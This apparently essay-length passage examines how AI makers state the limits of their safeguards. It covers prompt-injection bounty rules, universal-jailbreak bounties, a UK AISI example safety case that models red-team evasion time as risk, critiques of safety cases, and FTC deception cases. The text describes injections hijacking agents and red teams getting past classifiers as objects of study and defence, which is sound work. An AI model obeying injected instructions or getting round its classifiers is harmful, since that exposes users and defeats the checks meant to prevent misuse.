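Google's row looks contradictory, since a prompt injection can change a victim's account. Whether a report of an injection qualifies presumably depends on what the injection does. An injection that only makes a model write something rude is a content issue, which Google wants people to report through the product instead.

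OpenAI's 50% threshold is a sensible way to sort reports about a system whose behavior varies, but it doesn't measure safety. An injection that works one time in five falls below it, yet an attacker who got that injection in front of 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 200.

A single guardrail failure can disprove the maker's claim if that claim is narrow enough, and two bounty programs invited outsiders to find one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of its classifiers against weapons of mass destruction, meaning a jailbreak that works across many requests.

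A bounty policy is a weaker statement than Microsoft's criteria for Windows because it covers which reports a company pays for, not which flaws it will fix. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Google listed two results of prompt injection in Antigravity, its coding tool, as "known issues", which meant that reports of them earned no reward even though Google was working on fixes. Conversely, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub paid for reports of flaws in their agents but published no advisories, so customers who relied on advisories would not have learned of the flaws. Anthropic paid $100 for a report of a flaw that it rated 9.4 for severity, and updated a section of its documentation.

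Makers can also treat the user's decision as the limit of what they protect against. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* covers a report that an attacker could take over a computer through extensions to Anthropic's desktop program. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which extensions to install and what to permit. VentureBeat says Anthropic generally treats "the user's trust decision as the security boundary".

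This position is coherent, and most software makers take some version of it. For example, a user who installs a malicious program can't blame the operating system for running it. But the guarantee then depends on people understanding what they permit, and about half of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues didn't claim to read permission requests carefully.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how to state such a limit well. In manual mode, the agent asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. Anthropic adds that "The boundary is a permission prompt", so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. To restrict commands at the operating-system level, the user has to turn on sandboxing. A developer can learn from this what the control covers, what it depends on and what to do if that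 isn't enough.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Regulators in some dangerous industries require companies to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. AI companies have started to adopt the idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they aim to write safety cases for misuse of their models.

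The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped to write a full example. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its developer adds several, including input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer then has to defend the claim that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above some threshold. Three narrower claims support it:

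1. The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. The risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies.
3. The safeguards do stay in place.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team with a financial incentive to get past the safeguards tries to get them answered. The developer records how long this takes. Whenever a red-team member would have been banned, the developer adds time to that person's record instead of banning the account, because a real ban would slow the search for other weaknesses. A separate test estimates how much time each ban should add.

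A mathematical model then turns time into risk. The expected harm per year is

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up, and p(t) is the probability of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards change only p:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

A person who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes E(r) more days, so the person reaches the same probability of success later.

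In an invented example, someone needs 100 answers and can use 5 a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds 30 days, for a total of 50. If 40 of every 100 people who try would persist for 20 days but only 5 would persist for 50, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers from 40 to 5. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The paper's printed formula for that baseline uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This is evidently a mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for people with no assistant.

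Unlike a miss rate, an estimate of 30 extra days still means something when attackers can keep trying.

### How the example handles doubt

Clymer and colleagues list their model's assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. If a new assistant led more people to try, the model would underestimate the risk. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

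Several branches of the argument end in "Expert assessment", including the claim that the model's assumptions are conservative. That is weak evidence, but a critic can see exactly where the argument relies on judgment instead of measurement. A statement like "Protected by advanced safeguards" contains no specific claim for a critic to challenge.

Safeguards can also get worse after release, when many more people look for ways around them. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing and promises to correct any problem within a month. That is fast enough in one simulation, where every safeguard fails at once and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. It would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days. AISI's own summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that developers may have to keep revising the case as threats and models change.

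The third claim seems to me the weakest. Its evidence is the developer's own policies and the judgment that any outsider is unlikely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were inactive on its contractor platforms for eleven months because of Anthropic's own setting. A case of this kind should include regular tests that the safeguards are running on every route, which cost far less than a red team.

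### What critics of safety cases say

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, where researchers did much of the early work on safety cases. They support the method but think AI researchers have borrowed its name and left out much of its substance. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly argue at release that tests found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash.

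This criticism applies only partly to the misuse example, because its developer continues testing after release. But the example starts with a finished assistant, and its argument leaves out earlier decisions such as the choice of training data.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case, the document arguing that it was safe, missed the main dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

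In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection, that people who set out to write a safety case will look for reasons to believe the system is safe. They face more pressure to do this when everyone expects the company to release the model anyway. He would prefer a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments.

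Greenblatt also gives the best objection to his own proposal, which is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. When evidence is scarce, people will conclude from a failed safety case that "they can't show it's safe", but from a thin risk report that "nobody has shown it's dangerous", and the company controls much of the evidence. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects companies to respond with bad safety cases. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticize it.

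*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, says the report's 104 pages leave out some risks and suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". A section like this would also be useful in the retailer's statement, where it could list store credit, false delivery records and many small refunds.

Nobody has settled this dispute with data. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conceded that the evidence for the value of safety cases "is poor". Most of it comes from reviews of earlier writing and from interviews with people who use the method. All three support the method, and Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique that recommends doing safety cases properly. They add that most safety methods lack such evidence, because no company will build the same dangerous system twice to compare two methods.

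### When an overstated claim breaks the law

A company that overstates a protection can also face legal action, including from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Accurate text further down the page may not make up for a misleading headline. If a company addresses specialists, the FTC considers how a reasonable specialist would understand the claim. A warning box deep in the documentation might therefore be enough for developers but not for shoppers.

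Zoom, the video-meeting company, advertised end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the participants can decrypt a meeting. In a 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Zoom itself held keys that could have given it access to meetings. The meetings were encrypted, but the protection was narrower than the advertised term implied. Zoom had already acknowledged that its use of the term differed from the usual one. It settled without paying a fine, agreeing to run a security program with regular outside assessments and not to misrepresent its security.

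Evolv sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools and other buildings. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how reliably the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the complaint, one school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without support and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

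Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The cases therefore show what the FTC is willing to pursue, but not exactly what the law prohibits. Still, a retailer that advertised refunds "secured by AI that can't be fooled" would be contradicting its own tests.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. It issued the orders under its authority to conduct studies, so they imply no finding against any of the companies.

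### Short labels and long statements

A short label is easy to read but also easy to misunderstand, as "Autopilot" was in Teoh's survey. Zoom's customers had little reason to suspect that the company gave "end-to-end" an unusual meaning.

Longer statements have the opposite problem. Browsers' explanations of private browsing left most misconceptions in place even when participants had just read them, and many people won't read 104 pages about risk. These findings are about the public, however. It appears that no one has tested whether developers who receive a precise statement set up their guardrails better than those who see only a product name. Microsoft's list of boundaries has been public since 2018, but there seems to be no study of whether fewer companies now mistake containers for boundaries.

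Precise statements can also help attackers. If the retailer announces that its filter doesn't read receipts, a dishonest customer learns where to put misleading text. This risk is plausible, but its size is unknown, because nobody appears to have compared attacks before and after a company published such limits. Attackers can find many of these limits by trial and error anyway. Clymer and colleagues give their red team information about the safeguards, so their risk estimate doesn't depend on secrecy. If a company doesn't disclose a gap, customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves.

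Different readers need different details, so disclosure doesn't have to be all or nothing. A company that builds on someone else's filter needs to know what the filter covers and whether it fails open, but not the wording of the attacks that got through. Greenblatt suggests that companies publish redacted risk reports under a stated policy and have outside reviewers read the full version and comment on whether the redactions hide important evidence. The retailer could do the same on a small scale by giving its bank the full statement and test results, and leaving the gap in receipts out of the public version until the engineers have closed it.

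A settings page with room for "Advanced input protection" also has room for "Checks typed messages only", which is more precise. The retailer can tell its customers that an employee approves every refund above $50, but it can't promise that the employee will notice every bad one.
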